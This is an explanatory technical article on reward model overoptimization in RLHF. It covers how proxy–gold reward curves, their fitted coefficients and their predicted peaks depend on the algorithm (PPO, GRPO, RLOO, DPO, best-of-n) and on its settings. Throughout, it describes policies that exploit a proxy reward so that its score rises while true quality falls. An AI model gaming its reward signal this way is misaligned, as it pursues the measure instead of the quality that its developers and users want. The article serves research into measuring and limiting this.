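# How proxy–gold reward curves depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm and its settings

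## What is a proxy–gold reward curve, and what is a training recipe?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for tasks like summarizing an article or giving advice, where people can tell which answer is better but can't write a formula for what makes it better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

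The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, is only a proxy for the quality of the answers. If training goes on long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality rises, levels off and then falls. The stretch in which the two diverge is called overoptimization. A proxy–gold reward curve plots a separate measurement of quality, the gold reward, against how far training has moved the language model, usually with the proxy reward alongside. A developer could use such a curve to decide when to stop training, provided that a curve measured with one training method still holds under another.

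### From comparisons to a reward model

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person reads a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

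P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and the zero point is arbitrary.

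The language model being trained is called the policy, because it is a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. As training shifts that distribution, the policy produces responses unlike any in the comparison data, and the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model learns to reward length, and training then makes answers longer than is useful.

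### A gold model in place of human judges

Fitting a curve to the fall in quality requires measuring quality at many points in many training runs. This is expensive with human judges, because the differences are small and each measurement therefore needs many labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model, the gold model, and defined its score as the truth. The gold model compares pairs of responses and always prefers the one it scores higher. Researchers train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels and optimize the policy against the proxy. At intervals, they also score the policy's responses with the gold model, but they don't use those scores in the optimization.

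Recent papers still use this design. *APLOT* (2025) uses a 27-billion-parameter gold model to score responses selected by 8-billion-parameter proxies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold judge, and reports how often the policy's responses beat a set of reference responses. This win rate has different units from an average score, so coefficients fitted to one can't be applied to the other. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the untrained policy averages zero and rescaled the gold score to a variance of one, so their gold reward is measured in standard deviations above the untrained policy's average.

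Because a gold model replaces human judges, the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The proxy and gold models may also resemble each other more than either resembles a human judge. An error they share raises both scores and doesn't appear as a drop in the gold curve, which could therefore look better than a curve based on human judgments.

### KL divergence and the distance d

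The horizontal axis needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy:

KL = average of log(π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)) over responses y drawn from the trained policy.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the initial policy gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives the first 90% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy instead always gives a response that the initial policy gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so software estimates the divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging their log-probability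 under the trained policy minus their log-probability under the initial one.

For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. Moving the two-response policy from 50/50 to 55/45 gives a KL of 0.005 nats, and moving it twice as far, to 60/40, gives 0.020. Gao and colleagues therefore plot reward against d, the square root of KL, which behaves more like an ordinary distance. The 90/10 policy has d = 0.61 and the once-in-a-thousand policy has d = 2.6.

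### The two fitted formulas

There is a way to optimize against a reward model with no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the initial policy draws n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is kept. Its KL divergence has a closed form, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning:

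Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α controls the initial gain and β the later loss, but their values are not interchangeable between the two. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at d = 0. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", which introduced it, says it probably fails close to the origin.

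The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward at the peak is β times d. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a gold reward of 1.36 when d = 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. It returns to zero at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. Many papers also use β for the weight of the KL penalty, which is unrelated and is written as λ below.

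### Five algorithms

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes the source of the reward, which determines what training maximizes, from the optimizer, which determines how training turns rewards into updates and how far each update may move the policy. A training recipe is the algorithm together with its settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the weight of the KL penalty, so two runs can use the same reward model but different recipes.

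Most recipes start from the same objective, the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the initial policy. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the reference. One can build this price into the reward by replacing r with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for raising R. The policy draws a response, receives R, and changes its parameters θ by

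θ ← θ + η (R(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x).

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely, and η is the learning rate. The baseline b is a typical reward, such as the running average over training so far. The update makes responses with rewards above b more likely and those with rewards below b less likely. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because b∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, but it makes the updates much less noisy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole response as one action in this way, since the reward model scores only complete responses.

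REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gets a better baseline by drawing k responses to each prompt and comparing every response with the average of the others:

θ ← θ + η × (1/k) Σᵢ [Rᵢ − average of the other k − 1 rewards] ∇log π(yᵢ|x).

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each one's baseline is the average reward of the other three, the best response has a baseline of 2 and gets a weight of +4, while the worst has a baseline of 3.67 and gets a weight of −2.67. The response with a reward of 3 also has a baseline of 3, so its weight is zero and it has no effect on the update. Because each baseline excludes the response's own reward, subtracting it keeps the average update correct.

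Proximal policy optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and was built for repeated updates on the same batch of data. In language models it works token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward still to come at each token, and the advantage Aₜ measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. PPO also tracks the ratio ρₜ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under π_old, the policy that generated the batch. The update climbs the gradient of a clipped objective:

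θ ← θ + η ∇ average of min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ).

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the batch was generated. Once its probability passes 0.12, its term in the objective becomes flat and the batch stops pushing the probability up. If the advantage is negative, the batch stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.08. The clip compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, not with the initial policy, so it slows the change from each batch but doesn't limit the total change over training. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the initial policy, and in PPO it is usually included in the reward at each token.

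Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the critic. It draws a group of responses to each prompt and computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

then uses Aᵢ for every token of response i in the clipped update above. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, outside the reward. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Rewards of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 yield exactly the same advantages, so a group that the reward model can barely tell apart pushes the policy as hard as one with large differences. Without the division, as Lambert shows, the advantage is the same as RLOO's up to a constant factor.

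Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids advantages altogether. It takes a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and each step moves θ down the gradient of

−log σ(λ[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, both measured against the reference policy. The original method uses a fixed set of pairs, often from another model, while online DPO draws fresh responses from the current policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version that Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the policy writes two responses and another language model picks the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a procedure that scores several responses with a reward model, pairs the highest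 with the lowest, takes a DPO step and repeats. From responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, it would keep those with 6 and 1, but the loss would not take into account the size of the gap between their rewards.

### What the settings control

For example, the recipe in *DeepSeekMath* is GRPO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, λ = 0.04, 64 responses per question, a batch size of 1,024, and one update per batch.

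The learning rate sets the size of each step. Batch size sets how noisy the direction of the step is, and the way one enlarges the batch matters. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive the variance of the gradient for N prompts with G responses each:

variance = H/(NG) + (G − 1)C/(NG),

where H is the variance from a single response and C the covariance between two responses to the same prompt. As G grows, this approaches C/N. Extra responses per prompt therefore cannot remove the noise that comes from having few prompts.

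In the same analysis, the learning rate that minimizes the bound on the loss is proportional to N·S/(1 + N·S), where N is the number of prompts and S is the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient. This learning rate grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts when batches are small or noisy, and levels off when they are large. The proof covers RLOO but not PPO or GRPO, which violate one of its assumptions, so the formula is at most a guide for those two.

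The KL coefficient λ sets how much the proxy reward must increase to offset a given divergence from the reference policy. Suitable values vary widely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses coefficients from 0.005 to 0.1 across four small models. Some recipes also replace the reference policy during training, which is called a reference reset. After a reset, the penalty no longer measures distance from the initial policy, though the curve's horizontal axis still does.

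The number of updates per batch is how many times the policy is updated on each set of responses. Lambert says one to four is common. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so the remaining updates use stale samples, also called off-policy data. Samples also go stale when one set of machines generates responses while another trains and the two get out of sync. In simulated robotics, Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates without clipping or a penalty gave an average score of −0.39, worse than a random policy's 0, while clipping with ε = 0.2 gave 0.82. Language models start RLHF with a much better policy, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the time in their runs and that removing the clip made little difference. With a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio is still 1 when the gradient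 is computed, so the clip has no effect.

### Stopping point, speed and curve

Changing a setting can alter the gold reward at the end of a run for quite different reasons. The invented curve above, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, illustrates them.

Suppose a developer trains once with no KL penalty and once with a moderate one. The run without a penalty reaches d = 5, well past the peak, and ends with a gold reward of 0.98. The run with the penalty settles at d = 2 and ends with a gold reward of 1.31. Both points lie on the same curve, so the penalty changed only the stopping point. Stopping the first run at d = 2 would have given the same gold reward.

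Now suppose the developer doubles the learning rate, and the policy reaches d = 2 after 500 updates instead of 1,000. Gold reward then rises and falls after fewer updates, so the faster run looks more prone to overoptimization when reward is plotted against the number of updates. But the two runs coincide when plotted against d, which shows that only the speed has changed. Speed still matters when training runs for a fixed number of updates, because the faster run ends at a larger d.

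In the remaining case, a setting changes the curve itself by raising β from 0.5 to 0.6. The peak gold reward falls from 1.36 to 1.17 and occurs at 3.8 nats instead of 7.4. At d = 5, the gold reward is 0.17, compared with 0.98 on the old curve. Changing the stopping point can't return the run to the old curve. Only this kind of change makes a fitted curve wrong for the recipe. If a setting changes only the stopping point or speed, a developer who measures d can still read the gold reward off the old fit.

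The curve can change even when the reward model is no easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. If a noisy recipe passes through the same gold rewards as before but needs 1.5 times the distance d to reach each one, the formula still fits, with α = 0.80 and β = 0.33. The peak gold reward is still 1.36, but it occurs at a KL of 16.6 nats instead of 7.4, so a developer who relied on the old coefficients would stop the run too early.

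## Under what settings was the standard curve fitted, and how sensitive are its predictions?

The reinforcement learning formula comes from one set of experiments at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, the company's instruction-following version of GPT-3, with prompts covering a broad range of instructions. All the policies and reward models were GPT-3 models. Before reinforcement learning, they gave each policy two passes of supervised training on human-written answers.

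The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Two smaller proxies scored close to chance and did not follow the trend, so the researchers left them out. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, always preferring the response it scored higher. The researchers also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

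Most runs trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. A few trained a 6-billion-parameter policy, whose gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the peak's location doesn't depend much on policy size, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that their design gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. If so, the fitted β is furthest below its true value for the largest proxies, and enlarging a reward model helps less than the fits suggest.

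### The PPO settings

Every reinforcement learning run used PPO, with λ = 0 except in one experiment on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues list these settings:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model learning-rate multiplier | 0.0167 | Step size when training the proxy |
| Reward model batch size | 64 | Examples per update of the proxy |
| Policy learning-rate multiplier | 0.004 | Step size when training the policy |
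| Policy batch size | 256 | Amount of data per batch |
| PPO clipping parameter ε | 0.2 | How far one batch can push a token's probability |
| Timesteps per rollout | 256 | Length of each sampled sequence |
| Minibatches per epoch | 128 | Number of pieces into which PPO divides the data for one pass |
| GAE bootstrapping parameter | 0.95 | How much the advantage relies on later rewards instead of the critic's predictions |

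Most of these settings are defaults, and the paper warns that others may give different trends. Its result on the KL penalty, for instance, did not hold under all the settings the researchers tried.

The list is also too short to reproduce the recipe exactly. The paper gives learning rates as multiples of an unstated base rate, so they can't be compared directly with the 10⁻⁶ in *DeepSeekMath*, for example. It also omits the number of passes over each batch. The two batch settings are ambiguous. If 256 is the number of responses in a batch, each of the 128 minibatches holds two responses, but if 256 is the size of a minibatch, one pass covers 32,768 responses. On either reading, one pass would normally mean 128 updates, nearly all of them on stale samples, compared with one update per batch in *DeepSeekMath*. The standard coefficients therefore probably describe a recipe with a fair amount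 of stale data, although the paper doesn't vary the amount.

### How the researchers chose and tested the formulas

Gao and colleagues didn't derive the two formulas from theory, but tried several and kept those that best fitted their experiments on reward model size and data. For reinforcement learning, they would have preferred a formula with a finite slope at d = 0, and they tried two of this kind.

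One alternative was d(α − β log(1 + d)), which starts with slope α but extrapolated substantially worse than the form with log d. log(1 + d) and log d are almost equal at large d (3.04 and 3.00 at d = 20) and differ mainly at small d (0.69 and 0 at d = 1). The choice therefore matters most for early training, but it also affects predictions for late training because early points help determine the coefficients.

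The other was a power law, d(a − b·d^γ), which has a third coefficient to fit. The best fits had small values of γ. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, and the power law becomes

d((a − b) − bγ log d),

which is the standard formula with α = a − b and β = bγ. The extra coefficient therefore gained little.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then drew samples up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was a strong test of the formula, which predicted the new gold rewards well.

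The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and compared the extended curve with the rest of the run. But they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula, and had rejected alternatives partly because they extrapolated badly, so the test can't count as independent confirmation. It also covered only longer training with the same algorithm and settings, so a curve that passes can still fail under a different learning rate or algorithm.

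Neither formula worked well for the proxy reward. Fits to its early values systematically underestimated its later ones, so the formulas can't reliably predict how large the gap between proxy and gold reward will become.

### Which coefficients changed with the reward model

For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every proxy size and let only β vary. β then fell roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters increased. On this account, a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't make the policy improve faster at first.

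This regularity makes the formula useful for planning. A developer could fit β for several small reward models, extend the line to a larger one, and compute the peak of a run that nobody has carried out. The researchers made this kind of prediction for the best-of-n peaks. (The caption to that plot gives the peak score as α/(2β), but this is the value of d at the peak. The gold reward there is α²/(4β).)

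The amount of comparison data had a less regular effect. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, more data raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted the peak gold reward directly in a larger experiment and found a simpler pattern. It used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A formula using log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well even over a 500-fold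 range of data. The square-root formula had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting responses from the untrained policy, which approximates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They leave policy training for future work, so their results extend the 2022 work's best-of-n results but provide no new values of α and β for PPO.

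### How far the predicted peak moves

The location of the reinforcement learning peak follows from setting the slope of the curve to zero:

gold reward = αd − βd log d

slope = α − β log d − β = 0

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

Because d* depends exponentially on α/β, small changes in either coefficient can move it a long way.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at d = e³ = 20.1, or a KL divergence of 403 nats. If a different recipe raises β by 10%, to 0.275, and leaves α unchanged, the peak moves to d = 14.0, or 195 nats, less than half the original KL. If the recipe instead raises α by 10% and leaves β unchanged, the peak moves out to 898 nats.

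The best-of-n formula is much less sensitive than the reinforcement learning formula. Its peak is at a KL of α²/(4β²), so raising β by 10% lowers the peak KL by 17% whatever the initial values of α and β. In the reinforcement learning formula, the effect depends on α/β. The same increase lowers the peak KL by 30% when α/β is 2, 52% when it is 4 and 66% when it is 6.

In the 2022 fits, α stayed constant while β fell as the proxy reward model grew, so α/β was highest for the largest proxies. Their gold reward therefore peaks latest, and if a change in training recipe altered β by a given percentage, their peaks would move furthest.

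An error in locating the peak reduces the gold reward fairly little, because the curve is fairly flat near the top. Suppose a developer trusts β = 0.25 and trains to 403 nats, but the true value under the new recipe is 0.275. The run ends with a gold reward of 3.52. Stopping at the true peak would have given 3.84, so training to twice the best KL lost only 8% of the available gold reward. The developer's forecast of 5.02 was much further off. Forecasting how good the model will be therefore requires a much more accurate fit than deciding when to stop, which can tolerate a moderate error in β.

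Gao and colleagues also apply the formula to repeated rounds of RLHF, in which developers periodically collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. After k rounds that each cover a distance d/k, the formula becomes

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak is then k times as far from the initial policy and k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, four rounds would raise the peak from 5 to 20 standard deviations above the initial policy. A gain that large is hard to believe, and the researchers say the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. They left the assumption that the coefficients stay constant for others to test.

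### Why a short run can't separate α from β

How precisely can anyone measure β? Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives

gold reward / d = α − β log d.

Plotted against log d, this is a straight line with downward slope β and height α at d = 1. Estimating β requires points spread along the log d axis. A run from d = 1 to d = 20 covers 3.0 units of log d, while a run measured only from d = 5 to d = 7 covers 0.34. With the same number of evenly spaced and equally noisy points, the standard error of β is about nine times as large in the shorter run.

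The errors in the two coefficients are also linked. Near d = 6, log d is close to 1.79, so the data determine little besides the combination α − 1.79β. If the fit puts β too high, it also puts α too high, and the two errors cancel inside the measured range but not outside it.

The three invented curves below would be hard to tell apart in a run measured from d = 5 to d = 7, or from 25 to 49 nats:

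| Curve | Gold reward at d = 5 | At d = 6 | At d = 7 | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL formula, α = 1, β = 0.25 | 2.99 | 3.31 | 3.59 | 403 nats | 5.02 |
| RL formula, α = 1.09, β = 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 3.54 | 194 nats | 4.18 |
| Best-of-n formula, α = 0.808, β = 0.042 | 2.99 | 3.34 | 3.60 | 93 nats | 3.89 |

The gold rewards differ by at most 0.06 at each distance, but the predicted peaks differ by a factor of four in KL. The third curve uses a different formula.

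Real data can leave the same ambiguity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and two related methods, using summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the logarithm belongs in the curve, and predictions beyond the data depend heavily on which formula is used.

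Holding α constant across runs, as Gao and colleagues did across proxy sizes, makes the estimate of β look more certain than it is. Suppose a new recipe follows the second curve in the table, but a researcher assumes that α is still 1 and fits only β to the points between d = 5 and d = 7. The fitted β would be about 0.25, the same as for the old recipe. The researcher would conclude that the new recipe had no effect and would predict a peak at 403 nats, when the true peak is at 194.

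Researchers who predict the loss of language models in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, have met the same problem. Their usual formula is

loss = A/N^p + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, studied what happens when every run uses the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The first two terms then shrink together as models grow. If p and q are close, the data determine the combined effect but can't divide it between A and B. The fitted formula works at the sampled ratio and fails away from it. The terms αd and βd log d behave in the same way over a short range of d, because log d hardly changes.

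Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to test whether varying tokens and parameters more independently improves predictions. Fits to these designs predicted held-out results better than fits to fixed-ratio designs in 97.3% of comparisons. For a proxy–gold reward curve, the equivalent is to measure over a wide range of d. Early training can supply only some of that range, since the formula probably fails near d = 0. The rest has to come from training well past the point where a sensible developer would stop. Setting λ to zero helped Gao and colleagues reach that part of the range, because nothing in the reward held the policy near its starting point.

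Comparing fitted coefficients across recipes can also mislead, because two recipes can have quite different coefficients and almost the same curve. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes fitting the pretraining formula separately for each of several optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. The fitted values of A and p were strongly correlated, as were those of B and q, yet the resulting curves were similar. The paper attributes this to the form of the law and the narrow range of N and D. For proxy–gold reward curves, it is safer to compare the gold rewards themselves at each d that both recipes reached.

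### Repeated runs and error bars

A 10% difference in β between two recipes is hard to interpret without knowing how much β varies between runs of the same recipe. Runs vary because the seed, a number that initializes the random number generator, affects the order of the prompts and the responses the policy samples. Gao and colleagues mention seeds only once, for a plot of best-of-n scores at n = 1,000, where most points are averages over several seeds. They report no repeated reinforcement learning runs and no confidence intervals for α or β. The smooth trend in β across proxy sizes suggests that the noise was not overwhelming, because large random errors would have made the trend irregular. But the trend doesn't show whether the noise was 2% or 10%, a difference large enough to matter for the peak.

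Scoring more responses gives a more precise estimate of one trained policy's quality. If the gold score has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1,600 independent responses gives a standard error of 0.025, which is small enough to begin separating the first two curves in the table. But this standard error doesn't include how much the policy would change if it were trained again with another seed. Successive checkpoints from one run add little information about that variation, because each one depends on what happened earlier in the run. Treating 50 checkpoints as 50 independent experiments therefore makes the error bars too narrow.

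Well-known fits have had this sort of fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate one of the fits in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide computing power between model size and data. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped before reaching the best solution. DeepMind had also rounded the published coefficients enough to bias the predictions substantially.

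Rounding can cause a similar error. With α = 1, a fitted β of 0.254 puts the peak at 356 nats, while rounding β to 0.25 moves it to 403 nats.

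## Does theory predict the same curve for every algorithm?

Most of the algorithms above are designed to maximize the same quantity, the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Exactly one policy maximizes it, and that policy has a short formula. If training always reached that policy, the choice among these algorithms couldn't affect the proxy–gold reward curve.

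### One optimum for each λ

With the initial policy as the reference, the best policy for a prompt x is

π_λ(y|x) = π_init(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on this formula, which earlier work had already derived. To check that π_λ is the maximum, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, this gives

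average proxy reward − λ KL(π, π_init) = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π, π_λ).

The term λ log Z(x) is the same for every policy. KL(π, π_λ) is zero when π equals π_λ and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse than π_λ.

In the earlier example, the initial policy gives each of two responses half the time. If the proxy scores the first response 1 point higher and λ = 0.455, the formula multiplies the odds of that response by exp(1/0.455) ≈ 9. This produces the 90/10 policy, which is 0.37 nats from the initial policy. If λ is halved, the formula multiplies the initial odds by 81, so the resulting policy gives the first response 98.8% of the time and is 0.63 nats from the initial policy.

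Lowering λ therefore moves the optimum along a path away from the initial policy. The initial policy and the proxy determine the path, and the gold model determines the gold reward at each point on it. The formula contains no learning rate, batch size or clipping parameter, so two algorithms that reach their optima end on the same curve, though possibly at different points.

Policies on this path have the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence. A run that leaves the path gets less proxy reward at the same KL divergence, but its gold reward may be higher or lower.

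### Runs that miss the optimum

So if the recipe affects the curve, training must not be reaching π_λ. One possible reason is that the algorithm has a different optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO does, as DeepSeek published it. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and its penalty acts like a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Its optimum multiplies each response's initial probability by 1/(1 − x) instead of an exponential, where x is the response's expected advantage minus the policy's average, divided by λ.

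GRPO's optimum can differ greatly from the standard one. Suppose two equally likely responses have proxy rewards that differ by only 0.01, and λ = 0.04 as in *DeepSeekMath*. The standard optimum gives the one with the higher proxy reward 56% of the time. By Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups, GRPO gives it 99.96% of the time, and would do the same if the rewards differed by 1. GRPO therefore increases KL on prompts where the proxy barely distinguishes the responses, which can change the gold reward at a given average KL. Removing the division and correcting the penalty restores the standard optimum.

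DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs changes the proxy as well as the algorithm, because it fits a reward implied by the policy itself.

A run can also stop before reaching its optimum. By the identity above, the objective falls short of its maximum by λ KL(π, π_λ). With λ = 0.01, a run whose objective is 0.05 below the maximum is still 5 nats from π_λ, so a run that seems to have converged may be far from the optimal policy. With λ = 0, as in nearly all of the 2022 PPO runs, the optimum is a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. The points on those curves describe policies still moving toward it, and the formula for π_λ doesn't determine the path a run takes.

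One idealized kind of training would stay on the theoretical path even without a penalty. If every update multiplied each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescaled, t updates would multiply it by exp(ηtr), which is the optimum for λ = 1/(ηt). REINFORCE doesn't do this. In a simple policy with one parameter per response, its average update changes each parameter by

η π(y|x) (r(x, y) − average reward).

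If two responses have the same above-average reward but one is ten times as common, REINFORCE raises the more common response's parameter ten times as fast. This widens the ratio between their probabilities, which the theoretical optimum would keep at ten to one. In a language model, responses share parameters, so it is harder to predict how REINFORCE will depart from the theoretical optimum.

Experiments with reference resets also suggest that the result depends on the path training takes. If training reached the optimum after every reset, i stages would multiply the initial probabilities by exp(r/λ) i times, giving the same policy as a single run trained to its optimum with λ/i. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering λ did not match the results of resets.

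### Best-of-n and the same path

Best-of-n also reweights the initial policy's responses, although it has no λ. If a response scores higher than a fraction F of those responses, best-of-n makes it about nF^(n−1) times as likely. This factor depends only on how the responses rank, while π_λ depends on the scores themselves. Cubing every proxy reward would therefore change π_λ but not best-of-n.

The two are still often very close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared them at equal KL budgets, using randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5.

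The paper also proved that the two methods converge for long responses made of independent tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the proof to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The extended proof requires the reward to be a sum of scores for groups of neighbouring tokens, whereas a reward model usually scores the complete response. It also shows only that the divergence between the methods per token goes to zero, so the total divergence can still grow with length. The same paper found that the two methods agree exactly on single-token outputs for only one family of reward distributions.

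If PPO also followed the theoretical path, its curve should nearly match that of best-of-n. In the 2022 experiments, however, Gao and colleagues needed a different formula for each, and PPO used far more KL than best-of-n. Those PPO runs therefore did not follow the path, and this is good reason to expect that another training recipe could deviate from it in a different way.

### The Gaussian case

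The theoretical curve is easy to calculate when the initial policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution. Let σ now stand for their standard deviation. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/λ) shifts its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. A shift of s has a KL divergence of s²/(2σ²), so at K nats

increase in proxy reward = σ√(2K).

At 8 nats, proxy reward has risen by 4σ, which requires λ = σ/4. Best-of-n reaches 8 nats at about n = 8,100. The highest of that many normal draws averages about 3.8σ above the mean, so the two methods' gains in proxy reward agree to within about 5% at 8 nats.

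If gold reward is also normal with standard deviation σ, and its correlation with proxy reward is 0.6, it rises 0.6 times as much as proxy reward, or 2.4σ at 8 nats. With σ = 1, plotting gold reward against d gives a straight line with slope 0.6 × √2 ≈ 0.85, which corresponds to α = 0.85 and β = 0 in the fitted formulas.

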